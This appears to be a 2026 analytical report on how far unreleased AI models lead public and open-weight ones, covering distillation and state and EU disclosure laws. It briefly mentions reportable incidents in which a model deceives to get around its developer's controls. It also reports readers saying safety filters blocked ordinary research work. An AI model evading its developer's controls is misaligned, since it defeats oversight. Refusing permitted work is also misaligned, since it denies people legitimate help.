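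Restricted models can also have visible effects outside benchmarks. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos to look for such flaws. But we can't tell from the count how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more people searching, and by June those people could also use GPT-5.5.

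### OpenAI's measurements of its base models

OpenAI's log-perplexity series, published on 22 November 2026, shows the existing frontier more directly because it doesn't depend on when a model is released.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
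| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The third column converts each average back into a probability, assuming natural logarithms. Small differences between the averages add up over a long text. Over 100 tokens, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means the newer model assigns the actual text about three million times the probability that the older model does.

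OpenAI says nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. It doesn't name the model at 0.76. That model's results surprised even OpenAI's mathematicians, who watched it solve one problem after another in a single Slack thread.

The curve is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Zvi sees a fall from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a huge drop by GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. OpenAI published the chart only five days after GPT-6.2 went on sale, and the company already had a better base model by then.

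Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation data and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). If GPT-5.2 was still near GPT-4's 0.91, log-perplexity fell by about 0.09 between the releases of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. That is slightly more than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

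OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

This is evidence against a slowdown at OpenAI in 2026, at least in pretraining. It also confirms that OpenAI's existing frontier is ahead of what the public can use. To measure that gap in months, outsiders would need to know when each base model was finished and when the public first got a product of the same quality.

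A given drop in log-perplexity also doesn't correspond to a fixed gain on Epoch's index (ECI). GPT-5.2 scored 153, 27 points above GPT-4's 126, though their base models had nearly equal log-perplexity. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public score rose 7.8 points in seven months, or about 13 a year. That is no faster than the usual trend, even though log-perplexity was falling quickly. Better pretraining may take time to show up in finished products, or gains from post-training may have slowed just as pretraining improved. The log-perplexity curve may also be misleading.

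### Why the perplexity curve is hard to interpret

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but thinks it is possible. Part of the concern is that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o onwards.

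Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens there are. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total error of 900. If the first splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the second into 950, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and about 0.95. Splitting the text differently is enough to produce this difference, which is a third of the fall from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model.

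If OpenAI's newer tokenizer produced fewer tokens and the company didn't adjust for it, the models after GPT-4 were better than the flat curve from 2023 to 2025 suggests. The tokenizer change can't easily explain the fall in 2026, because it came earlier. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* (Taylor and McCoy) proposes a normalised score that controls for tokenizers, and outsiders could use something similar if developers published enough detail.

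OpenAI also admits that its held-out data is limited in size. It tests all its models on the same data, so some of the random error cancels out when they are compared. The bigger risk is that the data isn't typical. OpenAI used its own codebase because its staff rely most on those results, and it says that the code scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 would be a poor guide to their general ability, given their training data. The same problem could affect newer models less severely. If OpenAI has put more or better code into its training data since 2025, the curve would fall faster than the models' ability in law or biology improved.

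A more basic problem is that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Imagine ten questions with two possible answers each. One model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% every time, so its top answer is always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.51 (lower is better). Another gives the correct answer 99% on eight questions and 40% on the other two. It gets two questions wrong but has a much better log-perplexity of 0.19, because it was so confident on the other eight. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind make the same general point.

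Log-perplexity also doesn't measure gains from reasoning training, so the curve could flatten while finished products kept improving. OpenAI expects log-perplexity to fall more slowly anyway as models approach its lowest possible value, which is unknown, but it expects each small improvement to bring a larger gain in ability.

### How many months ahead are unreleased models?

The available estimates measure different things, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

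| What is compared | Estimated gap | How it was estimated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 in preview and on general release | 13 days | OpenAI's announcement dates |
| Mythos Preview and the public trend for all developers | 1–2 months | Estimated ECI scores in *How good is Mythos?* |
| Anthropic's July model and public models in November | More than 3 months | End of training to METR's publication |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 4–5 months | Difference in score divided by the yearly trend |
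| Internal and public models in general | About 6 months | Informal rule of thumb from 2025 |

The 13 days are a minimum because OpenAI had the model before the preview began. Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is also a minimum, because it leaves out the time Anthropic used the model before announcing it. The figure of more than three months assumes that the July model was already better than any public model when its training ended.

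The gap of four to five months between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, both Anthropic models, measures how far Anthropic is ahead of its own customers. It overstates the gap for the public as a whole, who could use GPT-5.5 Pro within 16 days of the Mythos announcement. A forecaster tracking the public frontier would do better to compare models from all developers.

The rule that internal models are about six months ahead of public ones has the weakest support. People who follow the industry have often assumed it in online discussions, partly because OpenAI took about that long to release GPT-4. Others reply that the lead is usually shorter. They say exceptions such as OpenAI's 2025 mathematics-competition model are narrow and probably saw little everyday use inside the company. New internal models may also be less polished and too expensive for routine work. If a company's programmers choose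 a competitor's public coding tool over their company's unreleased models, those models are unlikely to be six months ahead at coding.

The dated evidence therefore points to a gap of a few months. That evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the estimates can't include models that no outsider has heard of.

### What a model could do with more effort

A model's results depend on how much effort people put into drawing out its ability, such as through better prompts, more computing time, extra tools and further training on the task. Researchers call this elicitation. All the comparisons above leave it out, because they treat a model as having a single level of ability.

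In the British AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, models got further through a simulated attack on a company network when the institute allowed them more tokens. With the same number of tokens, the restricted model, Mythos Preview, and the public one, GPT-5.5, were about equal. But Mythos Preview cost four to five times as much per token, so GPT-5.5 would probably have done better with the same amount of money. Which model ranks higher could therefore depend on whether the testers fix the number of tokens or the cost.

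Progress can also look faster or slower depending on whether cost is counted. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A chart of best scores would show the 5.2 points but not the lower cost. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came more from tools added around the models, such as programs that run code and check answers, than from larger models. If he is right, outsiders with good tools could get more out of a public model than its original test scores suggest.

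Testing shows the minimum a model can do. To establish the maximum, researchers would have to try many methods for a long time and keep failing to improve the results. They rarely do this because developers replace their leading models every few months and their base models roughly every year, so working with the next model makes more sense than studying an old one thoroughly. Researchers probably last explored a model's abilities fully with systems such as BERT, a 2018 language model that thousands of people studied and adapted for several years.

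The flat part of OpenAI's curve suggests how much ability can remain undiscovered. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the company's base models improved little by its own measure, but better post-training and reasoning methods helped raise the public score by 27 ECI points. In 2023, nobody could have found that much by testing GPT-4 with the methods they had. Forecasters can extend the trend in how much extra effort has improved earlier models, but this gives them a rough estimate of the undiscovered ability, not an upper limit.

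If every developer stopped training new base models tomorrow, public scores could keep rising for years as people learned to use the existing models better. A gap between developers' own results and public ones could also remain even if developers released every model on the day they finished it, because a company with thousands of spare chips can run far more copies of a model, for far longer, than most of its customers can afford.

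## Does holding a model back slow its maker, and how soon do others catch up?

A developer that withholds a model gives up revenue and customer feedback, but it may free some chips for research and gives its rivals less to copy. If the losses outweigh the gains, withholding also slows the developer's later models. The public only has to wait until someone else offers the same capability, and the restriction ends for good once an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has it.

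### What the developer gives up and gains

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for 63 days without any visible harm to its business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the company's annual revenue run rate above $65 billion by August. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. But revenue might have grown more with Mythos Preview on sale.

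It is hard to say how much more. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Mythos Preview would have scored about 161, and Claude Opus 4.7, the best model Anthropic sold for most of that time, scored about 156. On their estimate, those five points would have more than doubled Anthropic's revenue, which is implausible for a delay of two months.

The 19-day shutdown of Fable 5 gives a rough ceiling on the revenue lost in a short interruption. At its August run rate, Anthropic would take in about $3.4 billion from all its products in 19 days. The immediate loss was probably a small part of that, because customers could still use its older models and Fable 5 had been available for only three days.

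Many customers wouldn't have paid for the best model anyway. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong said that use of open-weight models had surged because flagship models were too expensive. Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. A developer that withholds its best model therefore loses the most business among customers with difficult work, such as long programming tasks.

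Holding a model back also reduces the feedback its developer gets from customers, and the effect of that loss is hard to measure. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5, but they thought Opus 4.5 gave users a better experience because Anthropic had worked longer on the software around the model. Developers improve that software partly by watching customers use it. Anthropic could still learn from some outside users of Mythos Preview, which about 200 organisations were using by June.

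Holding a model back may free computing power for research, which would offset some of the developer's losses. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, and that research costs are the main reason the companies aren't yet profitable. Serving customers takes a smaller share, and withholding one model frees only part of it. Suppose a company uses 60% of its compute for research and 40% for customers, and a two-month delay frees a quarter of the customers' share. Research then gets 70% instead of 60%. Over two months, the extra compute equals about ten days of research at the old rate.

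Holding a model back may not free any chips for research. Demand for AI exceeded supply in 2026, so customers who couldn't buy the newest model could have used the same chips to run an older one. The developer would have had to move the chips to research deliberately. Any gain in research would come immediately, while the lost revenue would mostly reduce the number of chips the company could afford a year or two later.

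Only the developers know how many sales they lost, how much profit each model makes and whether they moved any chips to other work. So outsiders can't tell whether a two-month delay speeds up or slows down a developer's next model, though the effect is probably small either way. A company that withheld every new model for years would lose far more, unless its rivals did the same.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

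Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in an earlier study that covered January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

Epoch's test for catching up is lenient. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the index, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The six-month figure is therefore a better guide to when an open-weight model is as good as a closed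 model, whose developer keeps the parameters private.

The stricter lag can change a lot in one day. On 19 April, the best open-weight model in Epoch's table was GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 149.94, just below the 150 of GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. The next day another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November, so the lag fell to about five months.

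Another group of researchers measured the lag on 17 benchmarks. They divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and recorded when a closed model and then an open-weight model first passed each step. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to pass several steps. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 passed some of the same steps when it came out on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months, on each of them.

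From about 110 such crossings, the group found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those whose questions are private. The lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Because few benchmarks include every important model, the group had to decide which crossings to trust. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first judgements, and the researchers overruled some they thought too cautious.

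Cloutier and colleagues also compared OpenAI's first reasoning model with DeepSeek's, but found a lag of 8.5 months instead of 4.3. On their score, which combines several benchmarks, the first version of R1 was still 12 points behind, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025. They conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. That pattern is based on three eras and depends on which models they chose to start from. In the latest era, an open-weight model took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5, which is close to half of 8.5, but six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is well over half.

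In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models only on cybersecurity. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding or exploiting a flaw. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also set the models a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

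Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on its cybersecurity index in October and one of about seven months on a visual test of furniture assembly.

| Measurement | What counts as catching up | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, January to May 2026 | Not significantly worse than the closed model | 4 |
| ECI, stricter test | A higher score | 6 |
| Nine public benchmarks | Passing the same step | 4–6 |
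| Eight private benchmarks | Passing the same step | 8–10 |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | A similar success rate | 4–5 |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Getting about as far | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | A similar score | 6–7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark. Developers of open-weight models may do this more, which would make their models look better on public tests than on private ones. But private tests may exaggerate the lag, because some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make a model perform slightly worse. AISI's results suggest that the lag is also longer on long tasks, though it tested fewer simulated networks than short tasks and considers that evidence weaker.

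All these measurements start from the closed model's release, so they leave out the time its developer held it back. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5, and claimed that it performed "competitively" with that model. K3 beat Fable 5 on the combined score that Cloutier and colleagues calculated, though they preferred Fable 5 for their own work. But K3 came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, the lag was about five months. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back until August, K3 would have seemed to be ahead of it.

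### What rivals learn from a released model

In distillation, a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't need the stronger model's parameters. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of answers were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

Rivals may have collected far more than that from Claude. Ynetnews' *Anthropic claims Chinese firms copied Claude model used by Pentagon* reports that Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using fake accounts to send Claude more than 16 million queries. MiniMax sent nearly 13 million of them, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way.

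Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs several-fold, but doubts that this is enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Smaller copies also perform worse. On a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A company usually also has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning.

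Restricting access to a model could therefore lengthen the lag by preventing rivals from training on its outputs. Suppose distillation cuts the compute a rival needs by two-thirds, and the rival's compute and the efficiency of its methods each triple every year. Without distillation, the rival would need about six more months to reach the same level. This assumes that it has no other strong model to copy. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after Anthropic announced the restricted Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's restriction probably delayed rivals by much less than six months.

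Announcing a model also helps rivals by showing them what is possible, even if access is restricted. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. A developer can avoid giving rivals this help only by keeping the model secret.

The dispute over K3 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge the effect of distillation. CyberScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to develop K3. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he defended "legitimate" distillation for making smaller models. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce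 Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that copying from American models contributed relatively little, if anything, and that Moonshot was simply good at scaling up known methods. The dates partly support this. Because of the government's shutdown, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when K3 came out, which is very little time to base a whole model on its answers. But Moonshot could have used those answers in the last stage of training, or copied earlier Claude models over a longer period.

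### Has restricting access lengthened the lag?

The best evidence that others remain behind comes from cybersecurity, the field in which developers restricted access most. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found K3 far behind the leading American models. In a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. When tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, those models took full control an average of 20 times, while K3 never did.

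The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Rivals can collect Claude's answers to ordinary programming questions, but Anthropic's filters block many answers about cyberattacks. A model trained on the collected answers would then pick up Claude's programming skills but miss much of its hacking ability.

Another possible explanation is that the best American models had improved unusually fast at cyberattacks in April, so rivals had further to go. Moonshot may also have concentrated on the coding and office tasks that its customers pay for. CAISI found that in cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was behind even models on general release, such as Claude Opus 4.8. For the comparison with K3, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show more than ordinary customers could get from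 those models.

If restrictions had lengthened the lag, open-weight models should have fallen further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, but the available figures don't show this. AISI measured a cybersecurity lag of 6–10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025, when Epoch AI's average for general ability was 3 months. In 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of 6–7 months in cybersecurity and 4 months in general ability. The extra lag in cybersecurity therefore shrank from 3–7 months to 2–3 months. This is only weak evidence, because the figures come from different tests and most of the period covered by the 4-month average came before the restrictions.

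It is also too early for a clear answer. With a normal cyber lag of six to seven months, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview in October or early November 2026. AISI warned in the summer that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If no open-weight model has made that jump by early 2027, the case that restrictions work will be stronger.

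### Do larger models keep their advantage?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will eventually come close to the leaders however much the leaders spend. They start from a scaling law for L, a model's average error in predicting text:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute. Under this law, the error cannot fall below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the error above that level.

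They then compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and increases its budget about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so the small developer's effective compute still grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader's grows 14-fold. After t years, the difference between their errors is

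1070 × C₀^(−0.155) × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ operations. Working this out for several years shows the gap growing and then closing.

| Years | Leader's budget | Difference in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

After ten years the leader spends about 340,000 times as much, but its advantage is less than half what it was at the peak.

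The time lag, however, grows. In this model, the small developer needs about 1.9 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one. It would reach the leader's tenth-year level after about 19 years, nine years behind the leader, even as the two developers' models became more alike. Real open-weight developers have much shorter lags, partly because their budgets grow too.

People who only want to run a model catch up sooner, because the cost of a given level of performance falls at least ninefold a year, according to an estimate used by Gundlach and colleagues. In their data, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the performance of the best models at any price. Their evidence on training was inconclusive, and the gap there may even have been growing. Falling costs don't help customers who want a withheld model until its developer sells it or a rival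 matches it.

The argument depends on whether a small difference in error means a small difference in ability. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by only about 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI measured this on different text, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they are a reason not to dismiss a difference of 0.09. Small differences also add up over a long task. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time, compared with 36% for one that gets 98% right.

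Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not apply to reinforcement learning or to training on data that AI systems generate. They argue that models converge because predicting human text takes a limited number of skills, but models trained by trial and error can learn skills that the text doesn't contain. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, so the argument fits today's models less well than those of 2023. Also, in a contest such as one between an attacker and a defender, even a slight advantage can decide who wins.

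An open-weight model doesn't have to match the best closed one to make a restricted skill widely available. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could develop attacks on Firefox by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

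## What developers must disclose about unreleased models, and who can check

Outsiders learn about an unreleased model only from its developer, the developer's staff or someone the developer has given access. To estimate how far the best existing models are ahead of the best public ones, a forecaster would want to know whether an unreleased model exists, how capable it is, when its training ended, whether staff already use it and how much compute it took. American states and the European Union now require developers to report on their internal use of AI, but mostly to officials who keep the reports confidential.

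### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, set the thresholds that New York and Illinois also use. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

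A developer must publish a report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to a third party, but not for a model that only its staff use. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The requirement exempts access by third parties that mainly develop or evaluate the model, but not access by vetted customers. The restricted release of Mythos Preview in April therefore probably required a public report, and Anthropic published one.

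A large developer's main duty for unreleased models is to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months unless it notifies the office of "another reasonable schedule." The law doesn't list what the summary must contain, so a developer could probably comply without naming a model or giving the date its training ended. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the provision that allows this doesn't mention the summaries.

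New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same quarterly summary, but developers need the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to use a different schedule. That office may share the summaries with other government bodies. Large developers must also file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. It lists their names, offices, main owners and contacts, but not their models.

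Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The details here come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, so some may have changed. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

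The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own safety framework, which must cover internal use. The auditor would therefore probably encounter unreleased models, but doesn't have to test them or publish how capable they are.

All three states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, including those from internal use, but they define these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters, even those of the best unreleased model, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The same applies to losing control of a model. Deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so a similar incident would probably be reportable only if it involved this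 kind of deception.

Employees are another source of information. In California, staff who work on the risk of such incidents can take serious concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and their employer may not retaliate. This protection doesn't cover talking to journalists, as the sources for Mills's Axios report did. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law.

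| Law | Does internal use trigger a duty? | Regular reports | Deadline for incidents | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Yes | Risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months | 15 days | Safety frameworks, reports on released models, anonymised incident data from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes | Risk summaries to the new state office every three months | 72 hours | The same, with incident data from 2028 |
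| Illinois, from January 2027 | Yes | Risk summaries to the emergency management agency every three months; yearly audits from 2028 | 72 hours | The same, with incident data from 2029, plus redacted audits |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | Probably, for use in the EU | Safety framework to regulators; detailed reports when a model goes on the market | Reports required throughout a model's life | Internal models' detailed results stay out of view |

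In all three states, an incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury has a 24-hour deadline.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes at its August revenue rate. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. But a company may worry more about a public court case than the fine, especially after it lists on the stock market.

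### Does the EU cover models that are not for sale?

The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that this probably includes internal deployment in the EU. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they don't think a company could use this exemption for AI that speeds up its commercial development. An American developer whose staff use an unreleased model only in California may be outside the Act, since their argument depends on use within the EU.

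Developers that sign the accompanying Code of Practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. They must reassess a model if, for example, its computing power or access to tools changes enough to undermine their earlier safety case. They also report serious incidents, such as major cybersecurity breaches, even if they never release the model.

It is less clear how much regulators would learn about a purely internal model. Kwon and Casper say regulators would mainly receive the developer's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. The Code requires the detailed report, with test results and capabilities, only when a developer places a model on the market. But they also point to a passage in the Act under which building a model into a system for the company's own use counts as placing it on the market. On that reading, the developer would arguably owe the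 detailed report too, though a regulator or a court may have to settle this.

### Gaps that later law has and hasn't closed

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three general weaknesses in these rules. They had already examined the main provisions of New York's law, so Illinois's later law is the important test.

California and New York expect developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, which leaves the scope unclear. Illinois lawmakers used the same word without defining it. New York's new office can write rules, so it could still define the term.

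Internal models also change continuously. A developer might assess a model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools every day in February. The model could be much more capable by March, but a developer that considers each change minor has nothing to report until the next quarterly summary. Illinois also lets developers decide which changes are substantial. Auditors there could object if a company ignored its own criteria, but they couldn't impose stricter ones.

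The last weakness is that officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would have let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and parameters. But the department would have needed to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant models would have applied only once a model left the company. Officials can learn which companies to watch from registration in New York and a similar requirement in Illinois, but not what those companies have built.

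Illinois has partly closed this last gap. From 2028, a yearly audit will let someone other than the developer compare its claims with its internal documents. But a yearly audit is a slow way to learn about models that may be out of date within months. Kwon and Casper suggest continuous records that officials can inspect, or duties that begin once a model has done a certain amount of computing work. This amount is easier to verify than whether a company "relies on" a model, but it is a rougher guide to danger.

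None of the three state laws expressly requires a developer to report when it finished training an unreleased model or exactly how much compute it used. A developer covered by these laws has trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but that figure is only a minimum for the compute used. So even an official who read every summary might be unable to calculate the release lag.

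### What developers disclose voluntarily

So far, the public has learned more from voluntary disclosures, such as Anthropic's August risk report on Model 2 and OpenAI's perplexity chart, but the developers chose what to include in both. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so readers have more reason to trust a risk report than ordinary marketing.

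Government institutes can learn about a model before customers do. The US government can ask for early access under the June executive order, and the British AI Security Institute tested Fable 5.2 before its release. These tests mostly cover models that a company intends to release. Testers might never see a model that a company plans to keep for its own research, unless the company offers it.

Outside evaluators often have to keep quiet until release as well. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a summer 2026 essay, a METR employee said METR usually describes its access in its published evaluation. If the model were still secret, METR would probably raise problems with the developer first, and warn the government if poor access left it unable to rule out an imminent catastrophe. The employee, who works on testing methods rather than the tests themselves, called this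 a guess.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September would have more regular access, but neither man gave a starting date. METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic is the best evidence of what such access can reveal, because it gave the public approximate completion dates for three unreleased models. But it was temporary and must have begun by about 20 August, before Amodei made his promise, so it doesn't show that permanent evaluators are in place. Anthropic also made cuts to the published findings, so access alone doesn't guarantee that the public will see the results.

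Later in September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and its auditors could inspect unreleased models if a company's terms allowed it. Unlike in Illinois, no law guarantees the auditors' independence or requires the company to publish their report. Forecasters would learn little from an auditor's appointment unless the company also published what the auditor could examine.

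### The case for equal access

*Model access for third-parties* argues that safety researchers, auditors and forecasters outside the leading companies should be able to use the same models as the companies' own staff. The proposal doesn't extend to the general public, rival developers or governments. Its main argument is that outsiders with older models would do research more slowly, and would fall further behind as AI did more of the work.

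The author illustrates this with figures based on the AI Futures Project's model. They show how many times faster AI would make software research.

| Date in the forecast | Company staff | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

With the same three-month lag, staff would work 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028 and about 20 times as fast in May 2029. The ratio rises only if the speedup grows faster than exponentially. At a steady exponential rate, a three-month lag would always produce the same ratio. The author expects the figures to overstate the gap, because AI speeds up many outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research.

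Even after a model is released, high prices, usage limits and safety filters can leave outsiders with less access than the developer's staff have. The author thought filters were a minor problem, but several readers disagreed. One said that cybersecurity filters had been a huge problem for research on controlling AI. Another, at the research group Forethought, found that filters blocked ordinary strategy work fairly often in about five days of using Fable. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had no version of Fable without the strict filters on AI research. By contrast, METR has said that OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without such safeguards for testing before release.

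People who check models also need different access from people who use them for research. One reader recommended letting outsiders fine-tune a model, examine its internals and write the beginning of its answers. An evaluator with only a chat window could easily miss abilities that a little extra training would bring out.

The same reader argued that company employees have a reason to support outside access. Most of them will not work at the leading company when safety work matters most, and even those who do might lose access if the company restricts its best model to a small group.

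### Security and trade secrets

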